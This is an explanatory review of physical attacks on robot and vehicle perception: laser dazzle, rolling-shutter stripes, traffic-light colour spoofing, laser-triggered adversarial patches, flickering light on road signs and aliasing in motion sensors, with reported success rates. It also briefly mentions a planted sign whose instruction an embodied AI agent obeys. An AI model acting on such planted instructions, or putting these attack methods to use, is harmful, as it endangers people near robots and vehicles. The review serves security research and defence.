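# Attacks on robot perception through light, electromagnetic signals, sound and timing

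## What does it mean to attack a sensor instead of an image?

A signal injection attack adds light, radio energy, sound or another physical signal to a robot's surroundings, and a sensor or its electronics turn that signal into a false measurement. The attacker needs no password and edits no file. The robot's software receives the false measurement from the usual device in the usual format.

Robots carry several kinds of sensor that can fail in this way. A camera records light on a grid of pixels. A LiDAR measures distance by sending out laser light and analysing its return, and outputs a point cloud, a set of three-dimensional points. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) uses accelerometers and gyroscopes to measure the robot's own motion. Many robots then use sensor fusion, which combines several sensors' readings into one estimate of the scene or of the robot's position. Each of these sensors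 contains a transducer, the part that turns light, sound, force or motion into an electrical signal, and the failure usually starts there or in the wiring just behind it.

Researchers studied attacks on sensors in medical devices before they studied them in robots. In *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019) trace what may be the first case to a side remark in a 2009 paper on a communication protocol, in which Rasmussen and other colleagues noted that radio energy could induce a current in an implant's ultrasound receiver, just as a real sound would. In 2013 Foo Kune and colleagues made such interference their main subject in *Ghost Talk*. They injected false audio into devices with microphones and found that interference from one to two metres away could stop cardiac implants from pacing or trigger defibrillation shocks.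 When the devices were in a saline bath, which resembles the human body more closely than open air, the range fell to about 5 centimetres. In 2015 Petit and colleagues attacked vehicle sensors, saturating a camera with light and making a LiDAR register false points.

### One measurement, from the scene to the action

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a cup. Light reflects off the cup, passes through the camera lens and lands on the image sensor. *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey) by Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) describes the stages that follow. Attackers have found ways to interfere with most of them.

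Light first passes through the lens. Some lenses move to focus, and sound can disturb the moving parts. Behind the lens, a grid of photosensitive elements, or pixels, collects electrical charge in proportion to the light. The two main kinds of image sensor, CCD and CMOS, differ in how they read out this charge. A strong enough beam saturates the pixels, meaning their output can rise no further, so light from the cup no longer affects it.

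Next, circuits amplify the charge and convert it to numbers. Many CMOS cameras use a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads the image row by row, so different rows record different moments. In the design that *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) describes, the sensor exposes one row while it reads out the previous one. A light that flickers quickly can therefore brighten some rows but not others. A global shutter exposes all rows at the same moment.

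Radio energy can also enter during readout. *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (2021) explains that the sensor cannot distinguish charge produced by light from charge that interference induces in the circuit. The amplifier multiplies both. If light from the cup produces 100 units of charge at a pixel, interference adds 20 and the gain is 2, the camera outputs 240, the same value that a cup one-fifth brighter would produce without interference.

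The numbers then travel over a data link to a processing unit. Zhang et al. (2024), in *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, studied cameras that send each row as a separate packet. When interference corrupts a packet, the receiver in those systems drops it and puts the next packet in its place, so the image loses a row rather than showing the wrong brightness. An image processor then reconstructs full colour. Each pixel sits behind a filter that passes only part of the spectrum, so the processor fills in the missing colours from neighbouring pixels. This can spread an error to nearby pixels before any AI model is involved. The processed image often also determines the exposure of later frames, so a bright injected light can affect pictures taken after it has gone.

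The chain ends with the software that acts. In an older design, one program detects the cup, another plans a path and a third drives the motors. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot actions. In *SoK*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe it as covering both planning and the choice of action, with conventional motor control below it. Such a model may never produce an explicit list of objects, so an engineer may have no intermediate result to check for a cup that should not be there.

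Nothing along this path normally checks whether the incoming signal is genuine. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen explain that cryptography can protect the digital link but not the analogue conversion before it. A signature can prove which camera sent an image even if the cup it shows was never there.

### Limits on pixels and limits on signals

Most research on fooling vision models starts much later in the chain. The standard adversarial example takes a finished image *x* and adds a carefully computed change δ, on the condition that no pixel moves by more than some small amount ε:

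*x*′ = *x* + δ, with |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel *j*.

A common choice for ε is 8 brightness levels out of 255, a change small enough that a person would barely notice it. The attacker can set every pixel independently and exactly within that bound. Making such a change on a running robot requires access to its software or data, which the mathematical formulation assumes.

An attacker who injects a signal is not limited to changing a pixel by 8 levels, and a beam can push a whole region to white. But the attacker cannot control pixels one by one. The result depends on power, distance, line of sight, aim and timing, and on optics and circuits that the attacker did not design. Unlike δ, a lamp can only add to a pixel's brightness, not subtract from it.

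In practice, distance limits these attacks sharply. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen report one attack on smartphone microphones in which doubling the distance from two metres to four required five times the transmitter power. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, collected the longest distances demonstrated in experiments: 7.7 metres for sound against sensors that do not measure sound, such as motion sensors, and 25 metres for a laser against a microphone. Radio attacks mostly worked at short range, because the energy has to reach one vulnerable part of a circuit. Long-range lasers usually needed a fixed mount to stay on target, which makes them awkward to use against a moving robot. More power extends the range but has drawbacks. Very loud ultrasound, for instance, creates by-products that people can hear.

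Attackers are also limited by what they know about the target. Xiao and colleagues note that an attacker can saturate an optical sensor without knowing details of the sensor model, since every optical sensor saturates. Shaking a gyroscope with sound requires knowing its resonant frequency, and radio injection requires knowing the frequencies at which the target's conductors pick up energy well.

Attacks on the scene itself fall between attacks on the image and attacks on the sensor. *GhostImage* (2020) distinguishes changes to an image after capture, changes to the physical object, and attacks on perception, which send a signal into the camera without altering the object. A sticker on a stop sign is a change to the physical object, because the camera captures the altered sign correctly and the model misinterprets the image.

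### A simple model of injection

Engineers commonly describe a sensor as a chain of stages, each of which takes the output of the previous stage together with some unwanted noise. If *x* is the true physical signal, *n* the noise and *y* the digital measurement, the whole sensor is a function *y* = *f*(*x*, *n*). In 2020 Yan, Shin and colleagues, in *SoK*, added the attacker with one more term:

*y* = *f*(*x*, *n* + *a*′).

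The attacker sends a signal *a*, and *a*′ is what arrives at each stage inside the sensor. The two are related by *a*′ = *h*(*a*), where *h* stands for everything that affects the signal on the way, including its spread with distance, the robot's housing, and wires that accidentally act as antennas. Much of the practical difficulty comes from *h*, which the sensor's maker did not design and often has not measured.

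The model also shows why disabling a sensor is easier than controlling it. A large *a*′ is enough to disable it, but to produce a particular false reading, the attacker has to know roughly what *f* and *h* do and also what *x* is at that moment, because the false signal is added to the true one.

Yan and colleagues ask where an injected signal enters and whether it lies within the frequency band that the sensor is meant to measure. Laser light that reaches a LiDAR's detector enters at the transducer, while radio energy that a cable picks up enters after the transducer, through an unintended path. Ultrasound is outside the band of a microphone built for human hearing. Vibrations of several thousand hertz are likewise outside the band of a typical accelerometer, which measures movements below about 750 hertz.

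A signal outside the intended band ought to be harmless, since filters exist to remove it. It becomes dangerous when some imperfection moves it into the band. Aliasing, the appearance of a fast signal as a slower, false one because it was sampled too rarely, is the clearest example. A digitiser that takes *F* samples a second can represent frequencies only up to *F*/2. A faster signal of frequency *f* shows up instead at

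*f*ₐ = |*f* − *kF*|, where *k* is the whole number nearest to *f*/*F*.

If a sensor samples a 20,001-hertz tone 1,000 times a second, the tone appears in the record at 1 hertz, which is the difference between its frequency and 20,000, the nearest multiple of the sampling rate. Between one sample and the next, the tone completes 20 full cycles and one-thousandth of another. The full cycles bring the wave back to where it started, so only the extra thousandth changes the reading, and over 1,000 samples those thousandths add up to one slow cycle. The digitised record is identical to that of a real 1-hertz sway. At exactly 20,000 hertz the sway disappears, but a constant offset can remain, which in an accelerometer would look like a steady push or a tilt.

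A filter in front of the digitiser should prevent this. But real filters weaken frequencies gradually, and Yan and colleagues cite work by Trippel and colleagues, who found accelerometers whose filters let too much through. Once the signal has been sampled, no later filter can separate the true sway from the false one, because both produce the same samples.

Amplifiers offer another route because real ones don't just multiply their input by a constant, but also respond slightly to its square. When the input is the sum of two fast signals, one component of that square is a signal at the difference of their frequencies, which can fall inside the intended band. Foo Kune and colleagues' false audio reached the microphones' output this way.

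### Where the definitions disagree

The surveys define the subject differently, so an attack that counts in one may not count in another. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen cover only "out-of-band" injection, which is manipulation through interfaces never intended for communication, using signals outside the intended range or of the wrong physical kind. They therefore exclude visible light shone into an ordinary camera but include infrared light. Xiao and colleagues divide the field into "out-of-range" signals, which are of the right physical kind but too strong or too fast, and "cross-field" signals, which are of a different physical kind.

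| Attack | Yan and colleagues | Giechaskiel and Rasmussen | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible laser saturates a camera | In-band, at the transducer | Excluded | Out-of-range |
| False laser pulses reach a LiDAR | In-band, at the transducer | Excluded | Excluded |
| Sound shakes a gyroscope | Out-of-band, at the transducer | Included | Cross-field |
| Radio energy enters a microphone's wiring | Out-of-band, after the transducer | Included | Cross-field |

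The broad definition of signal injection covers all four rows. The narrower definitions suit a sensor designer who wants to know which hardware flaw to fix. They leave out too much for a robot's owner, because a LiDAR that works exactly as designed can still report a wall that does not exist.

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots and other agents run by large AI models, classifies an attack by its "first compromised trust boundary", the earliest point at which the adversary makes some of the system's information untrustworthy. It counts later damage as propagation. If someone places a sign with a malicious instruction in front of a robot and the camera reads it correctly, the failure lies in treating the sign as a command. Shining a light that corrupts the picture of the sign is a different attack, because it compromises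 the raw observation. A defence against one of these attacks does little against the other. Better optics, for example, will not stop a robot from obeying a sign it can read.

The principle is good, but it produces a broad sensor category. Of the 58 attack records that Liu and colleagues had collected by 15 August 2026, 29 fall into this category, which includes edited pixels, printed patches and altered three-dimensional objects as well as light, sound and LiDAR interference. Yan and colleagues would exclude the patches and objects because they change what is measured without corrupting the measurement. The share of one half therefore shows that perception attracts a lot of research, but it is not a count of physical injection attacks. Liu and colleagues also warn that the number of papers on an attack surface does not measure the danger in deployment. Even a careful list of corrupted signals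 has gaps, since a false timestamp can assign a correct image to the wrong moment without changing any pixels.

### Disabling, adding and removing

Surveys usually describe two aims for an attacker: denial of service, which makes a sensor's output unusable, and spoofing, which makes the sensor report something false but plausible. For robots, it helps to divide spoofing into adding false content and removing true content, because the physical consequences differ. A robot that detects a nonexistent obstacle may brake or take a detour, while one that misses a real person may keep going.

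These aims also differ in difficulty. Light can only add to a camera image, so adding content is easier than removing it. Removing the cup requires an indirect method, such as washing out its part of the picture or disturbing the image until the model no longer recognises what is in it. Disabling the sensor is the crudest aim and the easiest for the robot to detect, since an all-white image rarely occurs on its own. The aims can overlap, however. Saturation usually just destroys information, but Yan and colleagues point to accelerometers in which an overloaded amplifier added a steady offset to the output, which registers as motion.

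### Why the robot's own movement matters

Unlike a program that labels photographs, a robot acts on its mistakes, and its actions change what its sensors measure next. Liu and colleagues describe this as a loop in which the robot estimates the state of the world from an observation, then plans and acts, which changes the physical scene it observes next. An error in the observation therefore leads to an error in the action and then to a new error in the next observation.

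Suppose a stationary robot's gyroscope falsely reports a turn of one degree per second to the left. A controller that tries to hold the heading will rotate the robot to the right at about the same rate. After ten seconds, the unattacked camera points ten degrees away from the cup. Its picture is accurate but no longer shows what the robot needs. In *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add that physical dynamics can amplify such a failure before anything corrects it. They also note that a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same perceptual failure in a LiDAR, so the attack concerns safety engineers as well as security specialists.

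Liu and colleagues consider the size of a pixel change a poor measure of risk to a robot. A large change may fall on a part of the image that the task never uses, while a small one as the robot grasps an object can send the arm off course. They would measure how far the path deviates, whether the robot collides with something and what state the scene ends in.

Feedback can also help a robot recover. If the false signal lasts for a fraction of a second and the robot then gets an accurate reading, it may correct its course before it does any harm. How often that happens depends on the robot's speed, how long the attacker can stay on target and whether the first wrong movement was reversible. An arm that misses a cup can reach for it again, but it can't undo knocking the cup off the table. Xiao and colleagues conclude that closed-loop control, sensor fusion and intelligent perception each help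 in some cases, but that none of them defends completely against these attacks.

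## What can a light beam aimed at a camera do to its picture?

A light beam's simplest effect on a camera is to saturate it. Each pixel can hold only a limited charge, called its full-well capacity. Small pixels hold less charge, so they saturate more easily, as *Automatic Suppression of Intense Monochromatic Light in Electro-Optical Sensors* (2012) notes, and demand for small consumer devices has kept pixels shrinking.

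With a perfect lens, a narrow beam would land on a tiny spot and spoil only a few pixels. Real lenses scatter it. *Estimation of Lens Stray Light* (2022) explains that the optical and mechanical parts of a lens spread laser light far beyond the small diffraction pattern that textbooks describe. Even so, the saturated spot grows slowly with power. Studies of infrared imagers, which *Invisible CMOS Camera Dazzling for Conducting Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2025) draws on for its work with a laptop camera, found roughly that

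*d* ∝ (*I* / *I*ₛ)^⅓,

where *d* is the diameter of the spot, *I* the laser's irradiance (its power per unit of area) and *I*ₛ the level at which the sensor saturates. Eight times as much light only doubles the diameter. If a spot covers a tenth of the picture's width, filling the whole width would take about 1,000 times the light, assuming the rule still held that far.

In daylight, a beam often blots out part of a frame and leaves the rest usable. *They See Me Rollin’* (Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues, 2021) describes how, in bright surroundings, the beam completely blinds one area of the image and its effect weakens quickly away from that area. The tint it leaves elsewhere has little effect on object detectors, which rely mostly on edges and fine detail.

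The camera's automatic exposure control responds to the extra light by shortening how long the pixels collect charge. This reduces the glare but also darkens everything the beam does not reach, so a robot may miss a dim obstacle at the far side of the frame. Köhler and colleagues point out that a simple check for an overly bright scene or a sudden exposure change reveals most blinding, but detection doesn't restore the picture. In *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers blinded the depth camera of a small self-driving test car with a laser to degrade its obstacle detection and braking, and used the recordings to study intrusion detection.

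Dazzle normally ends when the beam does. According to *Fresnel Diffraction Model for Laser Dazzling Spots* (2024), dazzling a CMOS sensor takes several orders of magnitude less power density than damaging it, and damage usually requires a high-power laser with short pulses. *Dazzling Evaluation of the Impact of a High-Repetition-Rate CO2 Pulsed Laser* (2024) reports that as power rises on an infrared imager, saturation spreads, then points, lines and whole areas of the sensor fail. At the stage of "functional damage", a quarter of the image is permanently lost. People who work near lasers already calculate the distance within which a beam can injure an eye, and *Laser Safety* (2023) applies the same idea to cameras, for both dazzle and damage.

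A beam too weak to saturate a camera's sensor can still change the picture's colours. *Rolling Colors* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) catalogued these effects. In its data for one sensor, pixels behind green filters register about 60% of the photons in green light, while those behind red and blue filters register under 10%. A moderate green beam therefore tints the picture green. A green beam more than six times as strong as needed to saturate the green pixels can saturate the others too, turning the picture white. The researchers also found that a laser on one part of the image led the automatic white balance to change the colours of the rest, and that moving bands of light made the camera refocus, temporarily blurring the background.

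### How a short pulse becomes a stripe

A steady beam affects every row of the image, but a pulsed beam can leave a stripe across only some rows if the camera has a rolling shutter. A short calculation gives the stripe's height.

Let *r* be the row time, the delay between the start of one row and the start of the next, and let *E* be the exposure time of each row. Row *i* then collects light from time *ir* until time *ir* + *E*. Suppose a pulse of length *p* begins at time *s*. It reaches row *i* if the row opens before the pulse ends and closes after the pulse begins:

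*ir* < *s* + *p* and *ir* + *E* > *s*.

Rearranged, the row number must lie between (*s* − *E*)/*r* and (*s* + *p*)/*r*. The distance between those limits gives the number of rows that the pulse touches:

*N* ≈ (*p* + *E*) / *r*.

With a pulse of 150 microseconds (µs), an exposure of 1 millisecond and a row time of 15 µs, *N* is 1,150/15, or about 77 rows. The pulse lasts only ten row times, but the stripe is much taller because each row stays open for about 67 row times, so many rows are open when the pulse arrives. About 57 rows receive the whole pulse, and about ten rows at each edge receive part of it, which gives the stripe soft borders.

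Köhler and colleagues use a version of this formula that counts whole rows, which here gives 76 or 77 rows depending on when the pulse begins. They tested their version on a webcam and a surveillance camera in a dark enclosure, and the predicted stripe heights closely matched the measured ones.

The formula also shows that an attacker cannot make the stripe arbitrarily thin by shortening the pulse, because even a pulse of almost no length touches *E*/*r* rows. The table changes only the exposure, keeping the same pulse and row time. The values for sunny and cloudy weather are those Köhler and colleagues found on the surveillance camera outdoors.

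| Scene | Exposure time | Rows touched | Share of a 1,080-row picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny day | 32 µs | 12 | 1% |
| Cloudy day | 200 µs | 23 | 2% |
| Worked example | 1 ms | 77 | 7% |
| Dark scene | 16 ms | 1,077 | Nearly all |

A camera needs long exposures at night. Köhler and colleagues put light levels at more than 30,000 lux on a clear midday, about 400 at sunset and close to zero after dark. With a 16-millisecond exposure, one short pulse reaches as many rows as the whole picture has, although some of them may belong to the neighbouring frame. Most rows receive the same amount of light from the pulse, so it veils or tints the picture evenly instead of leaving the sharp band it would by day.

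In bright sun, the camera exposes each row only briefly, so an attacker needs a stronger beam. A row that is open for 32 µs can collect only 32 µs of a 150 µs pulse, and the beam has to be almost five times as intense to leave the same mark as on a row that is open for the whole pulse. Fine stripes are therefore easiest to produce in moderate daylight. In a dim warehouse, a robot's camera is more likely to record wide bands or a general tint.

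A global shutter prevents the stripe because it exposes all rows at once, so the pulse reaches every row or none. Köhler and colleagues pointed a pulsed laser at seven rolling-shutter cameras, from cheap home models to a smartphone, and produced stripes on all of them. A CCD camera with a global shutter showed none, but the light can still blind such a camera.

Pulsed light is also relevant to cameras that merge exposures taken at different moments into one picture with a wider range of brightness. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) studies attacks on these cameras.

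### Many thin stripes and object detectors

Köhler and colleagues assumed an attacker who cannot see the camera's video and so cannot place a stripe on a chosen object. The aim was to make a detector miss as many objects as possible. They recorded real stripes from the surveillance camera and overlaid them on frames from 50 driving videos and 25 surveillance videos, producing about 7 million corrupted frames. They then ran two detectors on these frames, the faster SSD and the more accurate Faster R-CNN. An object counted as hidden if no box in the corrupted frame overlapped its original box by more than half.

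Splitting the same amount of light into many thin stripes hid more objects than putting it into one thick stripe. Thin stripes add false edges all over the picture, and small objects were affected most. At the exposure for a cloudy day, the strongest setting hid up to 90% of objects from SSD and up to 65% from Faster R-CNN. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 75%, and the paper does not explain the difference.

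These figures come from tests that added recorded stripes to video, not from a live camera whose exposure and focus could respond to the laser. Köhler and colleagues acknowledge this and say that most of their settings did not trigger such responses, though other settings might. The two detector designs date from 2015 and 2016, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to how current models would perform, but the laser's effect on the image does not depend on the detector.

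Stripes are also harder to detect than blinding. The researchers measured how much each frame differed from the one before it and set an alarm that normal driving never triggered. In one setting, this alarm caught every blinding attack but only 6.55% of the stripe attacks.

To test how failing to detect objects affects a vehicle, the researchers added the stripes to images from the main camera of a simulated self-driving car. A pedestrian or cyclist crossed the road ahead. The car used its LiDAR only to work out its own position.

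| Crossing the road | Detector | Collisions without attack | Collisions under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | SSD | 5% | 67% |
| Pedestrian | Faster R-CNN | 5% | 47% |
| Cyclist | SSD | 15% | 65% |
| Cyclist | Faster R-CNN | 0% | 97% |

The car often braked, but too late. Faster R-CNN lost fewer objects on the video frames, yet it led to more collisions with the cyclist. A detector's average score on single images is thus a poor guide to how it performs on the road, where a brief loss of detection at the wrong moment can be enough to cause a collision.

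### Changing the colour of a traffic light

*Rolling Colors* tests an attack that places one coloured stripe over a traffic light in the camera's picture so that the software reports the wrong colour. For the attack to work, the software must still detect the traffic light and then misjudge its colour. In the paper's tests, a stripe that covered the whole light barely reduced the detector's confidence, but one that cut across the light's edges often caused the detector to miss it.

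The researchers model each colour value of a pixel as the original value plus the laser's contribution, up to the maximum of 255:

new value = min(original + laser, 255).

Suppose a red lamp has red, green and blue values of 230, 40 and 30, and a green beam adds 20, 200 and 40. The result is 250, 240 and 70, which is yellow, because the lamp's own red remains. The stripe also colours the dark housing and the unlit lamps, which probably contributes to the misclassification, although the experiments did not isolate that effect.

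Yan, Xu and colleagues tested two recognition systems. One came from Apollo, an open self-driving platform by the Chinese company Baidu, and the other was built for a competition named after the dashcam company Nexar. They used five cameras and a real traffic light with lamps half the usual diameter. For each colour, they placed the light in 120 combinations of distance, position and direction. The table shows how often the attack produced the intended wrong colour.

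| Camera | Red to green, Apollo | Red to green, Nexar | Green to red, Apollo | Green to red, Nexar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board with a sensor attributed to Tesla cars | 31.67% | 28.33% | 73.33% | 99.17% |
| Xiaomi dashcam | 32.47% | 14.77% | 17.24% | 64.00% |
| Hikvision dashcam | 15.38% | 1.23% | 39.13% | 21.31% |
| OPPO smartphone | 4.44% | 59.55% | 32.22% | 45.21% |
| OpenMV development board | 17.39% | 0% | 47.37% | 100% |

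The paper's headline figures, a maximum of 30% for red-to-green and 86.25% for green-to-red, are averages across the two systems for the camera in the top row. Individual pairings of camera and system can score higher. The smartphone reached 59.55% for red-to-green with the Nexar model, but only 4.44% with Apollo. Many of the remaining attempts made the software fail to detect the traffic light. A cautious vehicle would then slow down, especially if its map shows a traffic light there.

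The paper does not explain why turning green into red was easier than the reverse. In one example, a continuous range of beam strengths turned green into red, while the strengths that turned red into green were scattered and looked random. But red-to-green was easier in two of the ten pairings in the table and in a grid search of simulated settings, where 22.59% of the settings worked for red-to-green and 9.63% for green-to-red. The asymmetry may come from the particular cameras, lasers and backgrounds rather than from something general about the two colours.

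To test the attack on a moving car without having to aim from outside, the researchers first put the laser inside the car and drove at 5 to 20 kilometres per hour. The software misread the light across consecutive frames in 23 of 27 trials, and the longest errors lasted more than a second.

They then moved the laser to the roadside, 40 to 80 metres from the car, and a researcher tracked the camera by hand. Light reached the camera continuously in 77 of 88 trials (87.5%, although the paper prints 89.8%). The colour changed as intended in only 28.4% of trials, and the researchers attribute the drop to unsteady aim. This rate is the best estimate the paper offers for a realistic attack. Red became green in 16 of 38 trials and green became red in 9 of 50, so the order of difficulty reversed.

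Yan, Xu and colleagues replayed their best results in a simulator to test the effect on driving. The simulated car began to brake or move less than half a second after the colour changed, and in some runs it drove through a red light and hit other traffic. Because they selected the best results, this shows what a successful attack could cause but not how often it would happen. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), a later study of printed patches against traffic-light detectors, lists synchronising with the camera and tracking the car as the main practical requirements of the light-beam attack. An attacker who cannot see the picture can't know exactly where the stripe has landed. Yan, Xu and colleagues therefore treat hitting the traffic light as a matter of probability, because a slowly drifting stripe will cover it only part of the time.

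### A printed patch with a laser trigger

A laser stripe has a colour, a height and a position, but it can't carry a detailed pattern. A printed adversarial patch can carry a pattern computed to mislead a model, but it affects every vehicle that passes, so somebody is likely to notice it. *L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two, using a patch that is meant to do nothing until a laser puts a stripe across it in one vehicle's camera image.

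The trigger lets an attacker choose whom to attack and when. It also makes the patch harder to find beforehand. Three existing patch detectors flagged the inactive patch in 2.5% to 4.7% of cases, but in at least 99% once the laser was on.

To design the patch, the researchers optimised it for two situations at once. If *x* is the scene, δ the patch and *t* the stripe, the core of the method is to minimise

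α · *L*(attack; *x*, δ, *t*) + β · *L*(benign; *x*, δ).

The first term is large when the patch fails to mislead the model with the stripe present, and the second is large when the patch misleads it without the stripe. The weights α and β balance these two goals, and further terms keep the colours smooth and printable. The method alternates between improving the patch and choosing a suitable stripe. It also includes noise measured from real lens scattering, which made a large difference. In digital tests on a fixed set of attacks, adding realistic stripes to the joint optimisation raised average success from 41.8% to 94.4%.

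To use this method, an attacker needs a camera of the same model as the target and knowledge of its vision software, or at least of similar software. The attacker also has to place a patch near the road and hit the camera with the laser. The researchers tested patches that hide a stop sign, create a false one, or make the software misclassify an object.

In the claim of over 90% success at 50 metres, the 50 metres is the distance from the laser to the car. The patch was between 15 metres and 1 metre from the car, which approached it at 5 kilometres per hour with one dashcam. The success figure also leaves out the attack that changes an object's class. With patches made for the detector under test, hiding an object succeeded in 100% of frames and creating one in 83.3%. These average 91.7%, close to the 91.9% that the paper reports. Changing an object's class succeeded in 68.7%.

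All of these numbers come from the best 50 consecutive frames in a recording of about 300, or less than two seconds out of ten. Over the best 150 frames, hiding an object still succeeded in 98% of frames on average, but the success rate fell to about 44% for creating an object and about 34% for changing its class. Success in a short window may be enough to make a car brake, but it doesn't show that the attack worked throughout the approach.

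The published averages for the stationary tests overstate the attack's success because they include recordings with the laser off, where "success" means that the patch did nothing. Across four cameras and three detectors, those averages are 99.8% for hiding, 88.4% for creating and 90.3% for changing the class. With the laser on, the results in the paper average 99.6%, 79.0% and 84.4%.

Hiding was consistently the easiest attack, and the laser may explain much of its success. Liu, Liu and colleagues note that a green stripe destroys much of the red colour by which a detector recognises a stop sign. The paper reports no physical test of the same laser on a sign without a patch, so its physical results don't show how much the patch adds. Creating a false sign is better evidence for combining the patch and laser, since a plain stripe would not be expected to look like a stop sign. Creation also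 depended most on knowing the target detector. When the researchers tried each moving-car patch on the two detectors it was not designed for, creation succeeded in at most 26% of the best 50 frames in five of the six pairings. In the sixth, between two versions of the YOLO detector, it succeeded in all 50.

The attacks succeeded less often at higher speeds. In tests that counted every valid frame, the success rate for hiding objects fell from 100% at 10 kilometres per hour to 84% at 50. The rate for creating objects fell from 85.3% to 52%, and the rate for changing their class fell from 69.3% to 32%. The researchers attribute this to poorer aim. Yet in a separate aiming test at 20 kilometres per hour, they kept the laser on the camera only 65.3% of the time, while they report hiding the sign in all 75 frames at that speed. These results are hard to reconcile without more detail about the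 runs.

The team also tried the attack on a small wheeled robot with an arm, programmed to stop when it recognised a stop sign. The attack's average success rate was above 80% in this test, which included the robot's own image processing and stopping decision. The team did not test a full self-driving system, in which planning software might ignore a sign that appears for only a second.

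## Can light cast on the scene deceive a camera but not people?

The laser attacks described so far depend on keeping a beam on the lens of a moving camera, and poor aim caused many of their failures. An attacker can avoid that problem by lighting a stationary object in the camera's view, such as a road sign, but people can see the sign too. Researchers have therefore exploited three differences between cameras and people. A camera can record flicker that is too fast for people to see, some cameras record infrared light, which is invisible to people, and driver-assistance software can react to an image that disappears before a driver pays attention to it.

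### Flicker that looks like steady light

*Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that people stop noticing flicker somewhere between 50 and 90 cycles per second. A lamp that flickers faster than that seems to shine steadily, but a rolling-shutter camera records the flicker as stripes. If the lamp's red, green and blue parts flicker separately, the stripes also differ in colour.

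For each colour, the brightness of a pixel is roughly

*I* = *A* + *B* · *g*,

where *A* is the brightness under the ordinary light, *B* is what the lamp would add at full power, and *g*, a number from 0 to 1, is the lamp's average output while that row was open. Both *A* and *B* depend on the surface. A red sign reflects little green light, so a green stripe barely shows on it, whereas a green beam shone into the lens would add green whatever the sign's colour. The surrounding light matters just as much. A lamp that matches the surroundings can double a row's brightness, but if the surroundings become ten times brighter, it can add only 10%.

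Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible Perturbations*, used this model to compute flicker that would make an image classifier name a particular wrong object. They tested ResNet-101, trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. Under the flickering light, it labelled a coffee mug as perfume in 84% of 167 phone pictures taken from different viewpoints (a figure caption gives 86%). Those pictures had an exposure of 1/2000 of a second. At 1/750 of a second, the rate was 72%, and the attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 of a second.

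The 84% is for a favourable pair of objects. Stripes can't produce an arbitrary picture, so the researchers first searched for wrong labels that were easy to induce. Even among those, success in simulation ranged from 99% for getting a mug labelled as perfume to 35% for getting a rifle labelled as binoculars. The simulated attack also became unreliable when the object filled less than about a tenth of the picture.

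### Holding the same wrong answer for many frames

Sayles and colleagues counted results for single pictures, but a vehicle's camera takes dozens every second, and its software can wait for consistent results across several of them. The traffic-light recognition in Baidu's Apollo platform, for example, uses a window of 1.5 seconds, or 45 frames at 30 frames per second. If the result keeps changing, the software may treat it as a fault and stop the car or return control to the driver.

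Stripes are hard to keep in place because the camera and the lamp run on separate clocks. Suppose the camera starts exposing each row 30 microseconds after the previous one, and the lamp's pattern slips by 300 microseconds relative to the camera each frame. The stripes then move ten rows per frame. On a sign 150 rows tall in the picture, they travel the sign's full height in 15 frames, or half a second at 30 frames per second.

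The car's movement causes a separate problem, because stripes that stay still in the picture would fall on different parts of the sign as the car approaches. A sign's height in the picture is inversely proportional to its distance, so it triples as the car goes from 30 metres away to 10.

Guo and colleagues built GhostStripe, which keeps the flicker in step with the camera's frame rate, tracks the approaching car and stretches the pattern as the sign grows in the picture. In the simpler version, the attacker doesn't control where on the sign the pattern begins and so cannot choose which wrong answer the system gives. The targeted version allows that choice, but the attacker needs physical access to the victim's car to install a device that detects when each frame starts.

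The researchers tested both versions outdoors during the day in partly cloudy weather. A car carrying a camera from Apollo's reference design drove towards a stop sign at about 10 kilometres per hour. The last column of the table shows the number of frames with the most common wrong answer or, for the targeted version, the chosen wrong answer.

| Light on the stop sign | Frames with any wrong answer | Frames with the main wrong answer |
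|---|---|---|
| Random stripes | Almost none | Almost none |
| Computed flicker without timing control | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| GhostStripe, simpler version | 81.5% | About 50% |
| GhostStripe, targeted, not adjusted for movement | 48.2% | 35.3% |
| GhostStripe, targeted | At least 89.5% in every run | 83.2% |

Without timing control, the flicker caused some error in more than half of the frames, but the same error each time in fewer than a quarter. The GhostStripe rates are averages, except where the table gives a minimum, and assume the attacker knows the classifier's internals. An attacker who could only query the classifier did slightly worse, with 73.4% for any error in the simpler version and 82.4% for the chosen error in the targeted version. The paper's headline figures of 94% and 97% come from the best runs.

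Distance and exposure both limit how detailed the stripes can be. A row exposed for one millisecond overlaps in time with about the next 33 rows, so it is hard to light rows within that span very differently. At 20 metres, a sign three-quarters of a metre tall fills about 150 rows of this camera's picture, which is enough for four or five distinct stripes at that exposure. With a four-millisecond exposure, the overlap grows to about 133 rows, and only one stripe fits.

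The measurements agree with this estimate. In a laboratory model at one-tenth scale, the targeted attack worked across the range of distances at exposures of 1/750 of a second or shorter. At 1/500 it worked up to the equivalent of 17.5 metres, and at 1/250 it never produced the attacker's chosen answer. Outdoors, the chosen answer appeared in 46.7% of frames when the sign first came into view and in more than 80% within 25 metres. Driving at 20 or 30 kilometres per hour instead of 10 made no clear difference.

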